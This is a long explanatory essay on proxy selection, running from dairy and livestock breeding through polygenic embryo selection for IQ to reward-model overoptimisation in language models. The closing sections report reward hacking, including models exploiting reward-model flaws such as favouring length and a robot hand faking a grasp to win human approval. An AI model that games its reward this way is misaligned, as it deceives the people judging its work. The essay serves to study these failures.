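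These are predictions from one small herd, and no calves have been bred to test them. Selection that strict is realistic only for bulls, and Nguyen and colleagues expect slower progress on farms.

### Milk and fertility

Leaving a trait out of an index gives it a value of zero. American dairy breeders did this with fertility for decades. According to Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*, the national index concentrated on production until 1994. Milk yield and fertility have a negative genetic correlation, so fertility fell as yield rose.

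The usual measure is the pregnancy rate, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period. Virginia Cooperative Extension (2005) reported that the rate in Holsteins had fallen by about 9 percentage points in 40 years, and attributed 5 or 6 of those points to genetic change. Ag Proud's *Genetic differences in fertility among U.S. dairy cattle breeds* puts the fall at about 7 points between 1960 and 2000, equivalent to 28 more days between calving and the next pregnancy.

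In 1994 the index began to include a measure of how long cows stay productive. Farmers tend to keep fertile cows longer, so this selected for fertility indirectly. In 2003 the index also added the pregnancy rate of a bull's daughters. The fall in the observed pregnancy rate slowed in the mid-1990s and began to reverse in the early 2000s.

The timing does not fit the 2003 change very well. A bull chosen that year would have had no milking daughters until about 2006, so the turn must have had other causes, such as the 1994 change or better management. As late as August 2011, Holsteins had shown very little genetic improvement in pregnancy rate. Slow progress is unsurprising, since only about 4 per cent of the variation is genetic. UW–Madison Extension's *Cow fertility in the post-genomic era* reports that fertility has a weight of around 6.5 per cent in the main American index.

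Meanwhile, many farmers had begun using hormones to synchronise ovulation, so that they could inseminate cows on a set day without watching for signs of heat. *Genomic selection and reproductive efficiency in dairy cattle* credits the recovery to both this practice and the new indexes.

Another change in practice had the opposite effect. Ag Proud's *Reproductive performance evaluations enter a new era* describes how farmers now wait longer after calving before breeding a cow again. If a herd waits 12 days longer, its cows become pregnant about 12 days later. By the conversion above, that delay looks like a three-point loss in pregnancy rate, although the cows are as fertile as before.

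The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, which calculates the American genetic evaluations, has since revised its model to allow for each herd's waiting period. The old model showed a downward genetic trend in fertility, and the new one shows an upward trend. CDCB (2026) explains that the old model had not fully accounted for long-term changes in herd management.

Observed fertility recovered, and the best current estimate is that genetic merit for fertility has improved too. Selection for yield had caused much of the original decline. It is harder to tell how much of the recovery is due to the index, because there is no unselected line to compare the national herd with, and one correction to the model reversed the estimated trend.

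Virginia Cooperative Extension recommended including fertility in an index with the other valuable traits instead of selecting for it alone. It observed that selecting for lower milk yield is one of the more effective ways to make cows more fertile, but would probably do farmers more harm than good.

### Retraining a genomic predictor

A breeder who selects on DNA also has to correct her predictor, which becomes less accurate with every round of selection. She can do this by measuring the trait in recent animals or plants and estimating the marker effects again. Judging by the barley simulations of Neyhart and colleagues, almost any recent plants will work for this in the long run.

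Retraining cannot bring back lost variants, so a breeder who wants to continue for ten cycles or more also has to keep more parents or protect rare variants.

Collecting fresh data also takes time. If growing and measuring the plants lengthens the cycle from one season to two, retraining has to double the predictor's accuracy to give the same progress per season. She can avoid most of the delay by selecting on the current predictor while the measurements come in and updating it a cycle late.

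The new records must also measure the target trait. If a dog breeder retrained a genomic predictor on quiet seconds every year, the predictor would keep predicting quiet seconds very well, including the part caused by deafness.

### What an index cannot fix

An index can protect a trait only if it includes a measurement of that trait, or at least of something related to it. No combination of a hen's own records measures the harm she does to her cage-mates, so Muir had to score whole cages.

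Fish farmers have a similar difficulty when they breed for fish that need less feed per kilogram of growth, because they cannot accurately measure what one fish eats in a group. In a simulated breeding programme for sea bass, Besson, Komen and colleagues (2020), in *The genetic correlation between feed conversion ratio and growth rate*, used muscle fat as a substitute, because ultrasound can measure it in a living fish. Its genetic correlation with the feed needed per kilogram of growth was only −0.39. A breeder who selects on muscle fat is again using a proxy, and fat will rise or fall for reasons unrelated to feed.

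The values in an index may also be guesses or in dispute. In a simulation of sea bass breeding, Besson and colleagues compared values based on a farm's profit with values based on the nutrient pollution it causes. Faster growth raises profit because the farm can produce more fish in a year, but more fish eat more feed and pollute more. When the genetic correlation between growth and feed needed per kilogram was weaker than about −0.2, the profit-based index made the fish grow faster and the pollution-based index made them grow more slowly. Nobody knows the true correlation in sea bass, so the simulation covered correlations from 0 to −0.8.

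Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa (2022), in *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*, note that the theory treats economic values as known constants, which they rarely are because they vary with time and place. Some indexes don't use economic values, but nobody has shown that those indexes predict total merit as well as possible.

Errors in the genetic correlations cause similar problems. If the breeder who wants constant feed intake uses a genetic correlation of 0.5 when the true value is 0.8, her index will raise intake by 0.18 kilograms a day in each round, and weight by 3.8 kilograms instead of 4.8. Such errors are likely in small studies. In the methane study, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation between methane and daily gain ran from 0.04 to 1.00. When Nguyen and colleagues assumed lower correlations, including 0.22 for this pair, the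 predicted loss in daily gain from selecting on methane fell from 9.7 to 3.0 per cent.

Lin (1978), reviewing the method's limitations, adds that selection changes the quantities breeders use to calculate the weights. An index that held a trait constant in the first generation may not do so in the fifth, so breeders still need a held-out measure or a control line after correcting course.

### Selecting more slowly or measuring more

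A worried breeder could simply select less strictly. The predictions for methane allow a direct comparison with the restricted index.

| Breeders select on | Animals kept | Methane | Daily gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | Best 10% | −20.6% | −9.7% |
| Methane | Best 30% | −13.7% | −7.0% |
| Residual methane | Best 10% | −13.7% | no clear change |

Keeping the best 30 per cent instead of the best 10 per cent reduces both the harm to growth and the benefit by about as much. Breeders who measure growth and adjust for it get the same reduction in methane with no clear loss of growth. Developers of language models have a similar choice between penalising large changes to a model and combining several reward models.

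Selecting slowly helps when the breeder does not know what she is harming. If she selects half as hard, she needs twice as many generations to reach the same point and can test twice as many puppies. She is more likely to notice a problem while it is still small, and she loses less genetic variation per generation.

More measurement helps only if it adds the right information. Nguyen and colleagues also used the abundance of 43 microbial genes in the animals' stomachs to predict methane. Adding these to the chamber measurements raised the accuracy of the methane values from 0.63 to 0.89. When the best 10 per cent of animals were kept, the predicted cut in methane rose from 16.8 to 22.5 per cent, but the loss in daily gain also rose, from 6.3 to 7.9 per cent. More information about methane alone makes selection faster, but that selection still harms growth.

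They then looked for microbial genes linked to both lower methane and faster growth, and found 41. Selecting on these alone would cut methane by 14.0 per cent and leave growth about the same. This is promising because stomach samples are cheaper than sealed chambers. But the researchers chose the 41 from more than 3,600 candidates using the same few hundred steers they used to predict the results, and 14 of the 41 had less than an 80 per cent probability of being linked to both traits in the right direction. Some probably looked good by chance, so the real reduction may be smaller. Nguyen and colleagues say their estimates need testing in independent data, which for this index would mean a herd that wasn't used to choose the genes.

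## Choosing embryos by predicted intelligence

Parents can choose an embryo by its predicted intelligence during in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs in the laboratory, grows the embryos for a few days and transfers one to the womb. A company reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculates polygenic scores, and some American companies now offer a score for intelligence. Parents who use this score have to wait about twenty years to see how the child turns out, and they never learn how the other embryos would have done.

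The score is an indirect measure of what the parents want. It predicts performance on a short reasoning test, which is a proxy for general ability, and general ability is a proxy for the good life they hope their child will have.

### From variants to a score

Researchers build such a score from the DNA and test results of a large group of people, checking millions of variants one at a time for an association with the results. According to *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, an essay by a critic of the companies, they then use more regression to shrink the variants' weights so that they predict well together, and add up the weights for each embryo.

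A genetic variant can count toward a polygenic score without affecting the brain. If it is more common in families that can afford good schools, it will predict test results among unrelated people. But it is useless for choosing between embryos of the same couple, because they would all grow up in the same family. The relevant evidence therefore comes from siblings. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict?* explains that the genetic differences between siblings are close to random, because each child inherits its own sample of the parents' genes.

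Studies disagree about how much predictive power remains when siblings are compared. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, a study of twins, found that about half of the predictive power came from differences between families. Herasight, a company that sells an intelligence score, reports a much smaller loss. In 4,642 sibling pairs from the health database UK Biobank, its score had 88 per cent as large an effect between siblings as among unrelated people, so it explained 77 per cent as much variation.

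One likely reason for the difference is that Herasight left years of schooling out of its training data, because schooling predicts less well within families. But the company has a product to sell, and outsiders can't reproduce its figures because it keeps the score's weights secret. It did repeat the analysis with a score built from published data.

### Schooling as a substitute for a test

Many scores for predicted intelligence are based on how long people stayed at school. A historian quoted by UC Davis explains that too few people had both given their DNA and taken an intelligence test, whereas almost any health survey asks about schooling.

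People stay at school for many reasons besides ability. Demange and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the genetic architecture of noncognitive skills using GWAS-by-subtraction*, took the genetic associations with schooling in 1.1 million people and subtracted the part shared with cognitive test results. The remainder accounted for 57 per cent of the genetic variance in schooling. It was associated with certain personality traits and less risk-taking, but also with a higher risk of some psychiatric disorders, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

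"Noncognitive" is a loose label for this remainder, which also includes any mental skill the tests missed and any family advantage correlated with the genes. Each standard deviation of selection on the genetic component of schooling would raise the remainder by .75 of its own standard deviation and the cognitive part by .66 of its own. NDTV's *Want A Tall, Smart Child?* warns that choosing embryos for educational achievement might raise the risk of bipolar disorder, which would be a correlated response of this kind. A score trained only on reasoning tests would not have this side effect to the same degree.

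### Thirteen questions

Most of these scores predict performance on a UK Biobank reasoning test, which gave volunteers two minutes to answer 13 verbal and numerical questions. Fawns-Ritchie and Deary (2020) had people take the Biobank's tests twice, about four weeks apart. Reasoning scores from the two sittings correlated at .61, compared with .99 for Tryon's maze, so nearly 40 per cent of the variation in reasoning scores from a single sitting is luck.

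The same people also took longer, established tests. A general factor from all the Biobank tests correlated at .83 with one from the established tests. That is good for such short tests, but a single 13-question test can't be expected to do as well as the whole set.

Companies correct for luck in test results by dividing the share of variation that a score explains by the share that is stable. If a score explains 11.5 per cent of the variation and 61 per cent of the variation is stable, the score explains 19 per cent of the stable part. This is a fair correction for parents to want, since they care about a child's lasting ability, not luck on the day of the test. However, the correction still counts any lasting knack for this particular kind of question as ability, much as the barking test counted deafness as calmness.

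Herasight estimated *g* from several tests at once to check whether its correction had exaggerated the score's link with general ability. Between siblings, the score correlated with *g* at about .44, both in the Biobank and among American children aged 9 and 10 who had taken ten different tests. Squaring .44 gives 19 per cent of the variance, so the correction does not seem to have exaggerated the link by much. The American sample had only 736 pairs of siblings, though, so its estimate could easily be off by a quarter.

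### From ability to a good life

Herasight's sibling data also include outcomes that parents might value for their own sake. The highest-scoring of ten embryos should have a polygenic score about 1.09 standard deviations above the average for the couple's embryos. Based on differences between siblings in the Biobank, that would come with about 0.17 standard deviations more schooling and 0.11 standard deviations more family income in adulthood. Siblings with higher scores also reported slightly better health and more satisfaction with their friendships, but not more general happiness or satisfaction with their work.

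The sample was too small to rule out a slight effect on happiness, but the gain shrinks at every step. Parents who chose the embryo with the highest intelligence score, hoping for a happy child, would be selecting on a measure with no detectable relation to happiness.

### The fourteen-point claim

On 18 September 2026 the New York company Nucleus Genomics announced Vitruvian, a new set of models. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, wrote that the intelligence model "can optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". The company does not alter any DNA. According to the news site Freedom Bunker, Nucleus's technical paper puts the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos at 14.3 points for a group of ten and 10.8 points for a group of five.

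We can check these figures in three steps.

1. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population. About half of the variance is between children of the same parents, so siblings vary around their family's average with a standard deviation of 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 points.
2. Nucleus reports that its score explains about 19 per cent of the variance in ability between siblings, after adjusting for the test's reliability. The predicted IQs of a couple's embryos should therefore have a standard deviation of √0.19 × 10.6, or 4.6 points.
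3. The highest and lowest of ten random draws from a normal distribution are on average 3.08 standard deviations apart, and for five draws the figure is 2.33. Multiplying by 4.6 gives gaps of about 14 and 11 points.

Press accounts of the paper don't report the sibling standard deviation, but working backwards from either of the company's gaps gives 10.6 or very close to it. Nucleus almost certainly did the same calculation.

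The advertised 14 points is calculated correctly, but it overstates the benefit of the test because it compares the top embryo with the worst one. Parents who don't pay for the test will pick an embryo more or less at random, so the benefit is the gap between the top embryo and the average one, which is half as large. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* notes that this gain is about 7.2 points by the company's own method.

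*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points from choosing among five embryos and 3 from choosing among ten. Those gains imply a score that explained about 4 per cent of the variance in intelligence. Because the gain depends on the square root of this share, a score that explained nearly five times as much would only about double the gain. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculated an upper limit by assuming a score that captured all the effects of common genetic variants, which explain at least a third of the variance. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then gain 9 points.

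| Basis of the estimate | Gain from the best of five | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Nucleus, without the reliability adjustment | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Nucleus, as published | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Herasight's sibling results | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Perfect score for common variants | 6.8 | 9 |

The second row assumes that Nucleus used the published reliability of .61. The fourth row applies the three steps above to Herasight's adjusted figures. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight claimed 6 to 9 points, which agrees with the fourth row if couples have between about six and twenty embryos. Nucleus also says that its score captures 62 per cent of the common genetic variance. Dividing 7.2 by the square root of .62 gives 9.1, which is very close to Gwern's limit, so Nucleus's claims are at least consistent with each other and with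 an older estimate made by a different method.

Most couples would gain less than the 7.2 IQ points predicted for choosing the top embryo out of ten. A typical IVF cycle yields about five usable embryos, and the best one does not always lead to a birth. If the transfer of the top embryo out of ten fails, the predicted gain from the second-best is about 4.6 points. The scores also work less well for people whose ancestors are poorly represented in the training data. Herasight's score had 66 per cent of its usual effect in African Americans and about 59 per cent in East Asian Americans, though the second figure comes from only 136 people. At those rates, a gain of 7.2 points would shrink to 4.8 and 4.2 points respectively.

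A couple also can't predict much about their own child from an average gain. If Nucleus's figures are right, the top-scoring of ten embryos would be the most intelligent only about one time in four, compared with one in ten for an embryo picked at random. Between two embryos, the one with the higher score would be the more intelligent 64 per cent of the time. Nearly a quarter of the children chosen as the best of ten would still be less intelligent than the average child the couple could have expected without the test. In large families with adult children, Karavani and colleagues similarly found that the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest.

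### The advertising ruling and the doctors' objections

A week before the Vitruvian launch, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's own watchdog, recommended that Nucleus change its advertising. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the division found the company had overstated how accurately it could predict disease risk, height, eye colour and IQ. According to Freedom Bunker, the division decided that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the most intelligent embryo in a group. Nucleus said that the division's conclusions were inconsistent with one another and that it would appeal.

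The ruling came too early to cover the Vitruvian figures, but they would not have changed the result, because a test that finds the most intelligent of ten embryos one time in four does not identify it accurately. The test can still have value, since it can produce an average gain of several points even if it is often wrong in single cases. The company could honestly defend a claim about the average gain if it stopped claiming to identify the most intelligent embryo accurately.

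Competitors have criticized Nucleus at least as harshly as the watchdog has. When Herasight launched its own score, it accused Nucleus of selling misleading and unreliable predictions. The accusation predates the new models, and Herasight had a commercial interest in making it.

In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the leading professional body for fertility doctors in the United States, called polygenic embryo screening "a nascent and unproven technology that should not be used clinically at this time". It added that choosing embryos for traits such as intelligence and height falls outside reproductive medicine. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told WYSU (2026) that current evidence does not support the scores' accuracy, safety or clinical value, especially for IQ. She also worried that parents might pick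 an embryo prone to a serious disease that the screening had missed.

Doctors who offer the test make more modest claims for it than those in the advertisements. In CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, a fertility specialist whose clinic offers Nucleus's screening stressed that it is optional and guarantees nothing. One of the clinic's patients, who paid about $10,000 for the screening, mainly wanted a healthy baby and found the other predictions interesting.

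No child chosen by genetic scores for intelligence has grown up yet, so nobody has measured the gain directly. Adult siblings are a good substitute, because they differ genetically by chance in the same way as embryos from the same parents. If a score predicts which of two adult siblings does better on an intelligence test, it should also predict which of two embryos would grow up to do better.

The critics quoted by NDTV reply that the siblings grew up decades ago, with different schools, food and technology, and that genes may work differently in children born now. That is possible, but a score built mostly on middle-aged and elderly Britons predicted ability about equally well in American children born this century. A gain of a few points is therefore likely. There is much less evidence on safety and on whether parents understand what they are buying, and the professional bodies have a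 stronger case on those points.

### Ten rounds without a grown child

A single round of embryo selection is mild. The chosen embryo has a genome that its parents could have produced anyway, and its score is well within the ordinary range. The risks grow if someone repeats the process.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) describes how a laboratory might repeat embryo selection over several generations. It would score a set of embryos, take stem cells from the highest-scoring ones, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these into new embryos. It would then score the new embryos and repeat the process. Each round might take six months or less, compared with about twenty-five years for a human generation, so ten rounds would fit into about five years. Biologists have made eggs and sperm from stem cells in mice.

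"Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement" (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos would add up to 11.5 IQ points in one round, less than 65 in five rounds and less than 130 in ten. These upper limits assume a predictor much better than any that exists. To gain 11.5 points, the score would have to explain half of the variance between siblings, and Nucleus reports 19 per cent for its score. If each of ten rounds using Nucleus's score added as much as the first, the total gain would be about 71 points.

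Later rounds of selection would produce smaller gains, because a predictor loses accuracy when breeders keep selecting on it. If accuracy fell by 6.5 per cent a round, the average rate in the simulated maize, the predicted gain after ten rounds would still be 71 points, but the real gain would be about 53. It would be smaller still once the embryos had lost some of their genetic variation.

A maize breeder can grow the plants between rounds of selection and retrain the predictor. In iterated embryo selection, no embryo develops into a person between rounds, so there is no new training data, held-out measure or control line. Nobody can check the results of the ten rounds until the resulting children are old enough to take a test.

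### Why more selection is riskier

In *Downside risks of genomic selection*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) argues that selecting on a polygenic score is a case of Goodhart's law. He gives three reasons. First, the score measures the trait imperfectly, and pushing it far beyond the normal range in effect means searching for the easiest ways to raise the score, whether or not they raise the trait. Second, the trait may stop being good for people at extreme levels, even if it is good within the usual range. Third, pushing the score that far may damage something else.

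His example is Robert Wadlow, who grew to 272 centimetres, about 15 standard deviations above the average man. He had circulatory problems and died at 22. A hormonal disorder made him that tall, rather than a collection of common variants, but if his height itself caused some of his illness, human development can't produce a healthy body of that size. A thousand variants for tallness could be disastrous together even if any fifty of them were harmless. A score that adds up separate effects would not reflect this danger, because nobody in the training data has all thousand.

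For intelligence, Benson-Tilsen lists possible problems with skull size and the brain's blood supply and energy demand, and asks readers how likely they are. In the essay, he tries to list every risk he could think of, including some he considers implausible.

Some risks apply particularly to repeated selection. Polygenic scores are based on people who were born and lived long enough to join a study, so they contain no information about variants that kill an embryo. Repeated crossing can also bring together two copies of the same ancestral stretch of DNA, which exposes harmful recessive variants, as inbreeding does. Benson-Tilsen points out that a laboratory could detect this by sequencing the embryos. Preventing it is harder, because a programme would have to start with 512 unrelated couples to run ten rounds without ever crossing two embryos that share a founding ancestor.

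### High scores and damaged traits

The online discussion *People who want genius superbabies* opens with the worry that variants that raise intelligence might also alter taste, emotional depth or moral intuition, which no polygenic score measures. The opening comment compares the result to a language model that scores very well on benchmarks but is unpleasant to deal with. According to another passage, selection will lower wisdom and kindness if some variants trade them off against intelligence and nobody can measure them well enough to include them in an index.

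One participant replied that intelligence correlates only weakly with the personality traits psychologists can measure, usually below .3 and often below .2. At a correlation of .25, a child four standard deviations above average in intelligence would be only one standard deviation from average in the other trait. Roughly one person in six is at least that unusual in a given direction, so the difference would be noticeable but hardly alarming.

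This is reassuring for a single round of selection, since a gain of 7 points would move such a trait by .12 standard deviations. But the reply uses correlations between people's measured traits, whereas the effects of selection depend on genetic correlations, and the two were very different in the Kenyan hens.

Suppose kindness is unrelated to intelligence among people today but has a genetic correlation of −0.3 with it, and the two traits have heritabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. One round of selection would then lower kindness by 0.13 standard deviations, too little for any parent to notice. A gain of 71 points would lower it by about 1.3 standard deviations, which would put the average child below nine tenths of people today. These numbers are invented, and there is no evidence that kindness has such a correlation. But nobody could know whether it does without a good measure of kindness, and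 the participant accepted that unknown traits might behave differently from the known ones.

### Many routes to the same score

The next reply was that there are many ways to raise intelligence, so there is no need to use harmful ones. The participant imagined IQ as the number of heads in 10,000 coin flips, with a standard deviation of 50 heads. If researchers know what 1,000 of the coins do, an average person has about 500 tails among them, and turning all of those to heads would raise IQ by about 10 standard deviations. Adding 50 IQ points takes only 3.3 standard deviations, or about 167 of those 500 coins, and there is an astronomical number of ways to choose them.

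This argument works well against accidental side effects. Suppose kindness depends on the same 10,000 coins, and turning a coin to heads is as likely to raise kindness as to lower it. Most of the effects of turning 167 coins then cancel out, and kindness typically changes by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, in either direction.

Having a large number of routes to higher intelligence helps less if there is a systematic trade-off. If 60 per cent of the coins that raise intelligence lower kindness and 40 per cent raise it, then turning 167 of them at random lowers kindness by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Turning only coins that raise both traits would avoid the loss, and about 200 of the 500 do, but identifying them requires a measure of kindness. The large number of routes therefore helps with traits that researchers can measure and include in an index, but doesn't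 protect the traits in the original worry, which nobody can measure.

### People who already score high

The best reply, and the easiest to check, is that a selected child's genome is natural apart from its high score, and some people alive today have equally high scores without any selection. Researchers could find these people and see what they are like. Another participant similarly argued, more informally, that plenty of people are 10 IQ points ahead of him and don't seem worse in other ways he cares about.

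In Herasight's data on more than 5,000 American children of European ancestry, those with higher intelligence scores had fewer psychotic-like symptoms, fewer symptoms of ADHD, more positive moods and no increase in autistic traits. These comparisons were between families, so some of the benefit may come from the children's homes. They also cover only the traits included in the questionnaires, at ages 9 and 10.

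The reply fails once there are no more high scorers to look at. The table shows how far each round of choosing the best of ten embryos would move the average score, starting from ordinary parents and assuming every round raises it as much as the first. The last column shows how many people in a group of 500,000, about the size of UK Biobank, would score at least that high.

| Rounds | Polygenic score, in standard deviations above average | Predicted gain in IQ | People out of 500,000 with such a score |
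|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 7 | 69,000 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 14 | 7,400 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 21 | 270 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 28 | 3 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 36 | none |
| 10 | 10.9 | 71 | none |

After one or two rounds, there are thousands of people to study. After three, there are enough to notice a large problem, though perhaps not a subtle one, and by the fifth there are none. The participant who proposed this check acknowledged that it becomes hard beyond about three standard deviations, which with today's score corresponds to a gain of only about 20 IQ points.

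Studying people with very high IQs instead would not extend the range of scores much. Most of them owe their ability largely to rare variants, upbringing and luck that the score doesn't capture, so their genomes differ from those that repeated selection would produce. UK Biobank's members also volunteered in middle age and were healthier than average, so if very high scores did serious damage, the people affected would be less likely to have joined.

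### Whether the change could be undone

The worry was that society could not undo the selection of a generation of children. Regression to the mean would not remove most of the effect in a single generation, as one reply claimed. Regression removes the part of a person's advantage that came from luck and upbringing, but a gain from choosing embryos by their DNA is genetic. On average, the next generation keeps half of the gain if one parent was selected and all of it if both were.

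Participants also discussed a risk unrelated to intelligence scores. Parents might select strongly against autism, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, and one participant feared that the world would lose some of its most original people as a result. The participant's evidence was that they knew brilliant people with a family history of these conditions.

The participant who defended selection most fully still wanted it to go slowly, at around 10 IQ points per generation. With today's score, two generations at that pace would reach the three standard deviations at which high scorers become scarce. By then the first selected children would be adults. Researchers could compare them with their unselected siblings and retrain the score on the results before anyone went further.

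## Training language models against a reward score

Developers of language models can score thousands of a model's answers, adjust the model and score it again the same day. The score usually comes from a reward model, which developers train on pairs of answers to give a higher score to the one people preferred. The target trait is how good people would judge the answers to be, and the reward score is the proxy for it.

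### Keeping the best answer or changing the model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The language model stays the same, so this is a single round of selection among n candidates.

The other way is reinforcement learning. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training usually also penalizes the model for drifting too far from a copy of the starting model. The cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

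Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far either method has moved the model from its starting point. For each answer the new model gives, they take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become, then average these logarithms. The result is measured in nats and is zero when the two models are identical.

For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. If *u* is the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer, choosing the best of n makes that answer n × *u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm gives:

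KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. The formulas below use its square root, *d*, which is 1.18 for ten answers and 2.43 for a thousand, so writing a hundred times as many answers only about doubles the distance.

### The curves from 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard experiment on how reward and quality diverge. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the result with the gold model.

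The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. These formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: true reward = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: true reward = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly that gain wears off. Both depend on the reward model and on the method. The starting model's average gold score is zero, and the unit is one standard deviation of that score.

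For best-of-n, the slope of the true reward curve is α − 2β*d*, so the true reward peaks at *d* = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. The gain falls back to zero at *d* = α/β, twice the distance to the peak. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers per prompt | Distance *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

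With these values, a developer who sampled a thousand answers per prompt would get slightly worse results than one who sampled 147. The entire gain would disappear only at about 24 million answers, so sampling somewhat too many does little harm in best-of-n.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1 and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that value of *d*. The second formula can't be right very close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite.

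Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, so quality declined more slowly. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than guessing. A larger language model started out better and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller model's.

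Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length in answers that are already far too long. Regression to the mean can't explain the fall, because on its own it only leads to a smaller gain in quality than the score suggests.

The experiment leaves out errors in human judgment, because the gold model's preferences are correct by definition. People can prefer an answer that only looks right. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

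### What later work confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on people's comparisons. These methods produce the same inverted U, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

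The 2022 experiment had found no clean rule for the effect of more training data, and Aouad and colleagues propose one. They prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed quality, the gain in true reward cannot exceed:

σ × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit the prompt. The first limit applies because a shift of *K* nats can raise the average of a normal distribution by at most √(2*K*) standard deviations. The second applies because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt. The developer can do no better than the best of those, just as a breeder can do no better than the calmest of her forty puppies.

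Aouad and colleagues then tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log *M*) accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0 per cent for one based on log *M* and 57 per cent for one based on *M*. √(log *M*) had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies.

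So adding data certainly has diminishing returns, though the exact formula is less certain. If the gain were strictly proportional to √(log *M*), a developer would need a trillion comparisons to double the gain from a thousand.

The rule also suggests how far to optimise, since there is little point in letting *K* grow much beyond log(*pM*). With 300,000 comparisons, the second limit is 13.3 nats if every answer suits every prompt, but 6.4 if only one in a thousand does. Because nobody knows *p* for a real system, a developer can't use the rule to find the peak, but can use it to decide how much further to optimise after collecting more data.

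The theory explains why true quality levels off better than it explains why quality falls. To show that the gain is achievable, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that is the best possible estimate of quality given the data. Optimising harder against such a proxy can never lower true quality on average. When quality falls, the reward model must be making errors that the best possible estimate from the same comparisons would have avoided.

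The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a stronger result, that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n methods. The result can't hold for every reward, since normally distributed, independent errors produce no fall. The survey also reports that reward models that reason before scoring are not necessarily harder to exploit.

### Rewards that leave something out

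A reward can also fail because it leaves something out, even if it measures everything it includes perfectly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who cares about several attributes of the world that all draw on shared resources, and a machine whose reward covers only some of those attributes.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer wants to maximize the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can't add up to more than 100. The machine's reward covers only revenue and engagement.

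Suppose the website starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for variety and well-being. The designer's total is 16. As the machine moves resources toward revenue and engagement, the total rises until all four attributes are at 5, where it is 20. The machine keeps going because its reward is only 10 and can still rise. If no attribute can drop below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two. Its reward and the designer's total are then both about 14.1, which is below the designer's starting total.

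The theorem gives conditions that guarantee this outcome or a much worse one. If, for every level of total value, the achievable states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set, then optimising any incomplete reward eventually takes the total below any chosen level, however low, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In practice, the condition on achievable states means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute are enough to satisfy this condition, given some technical assumptions.

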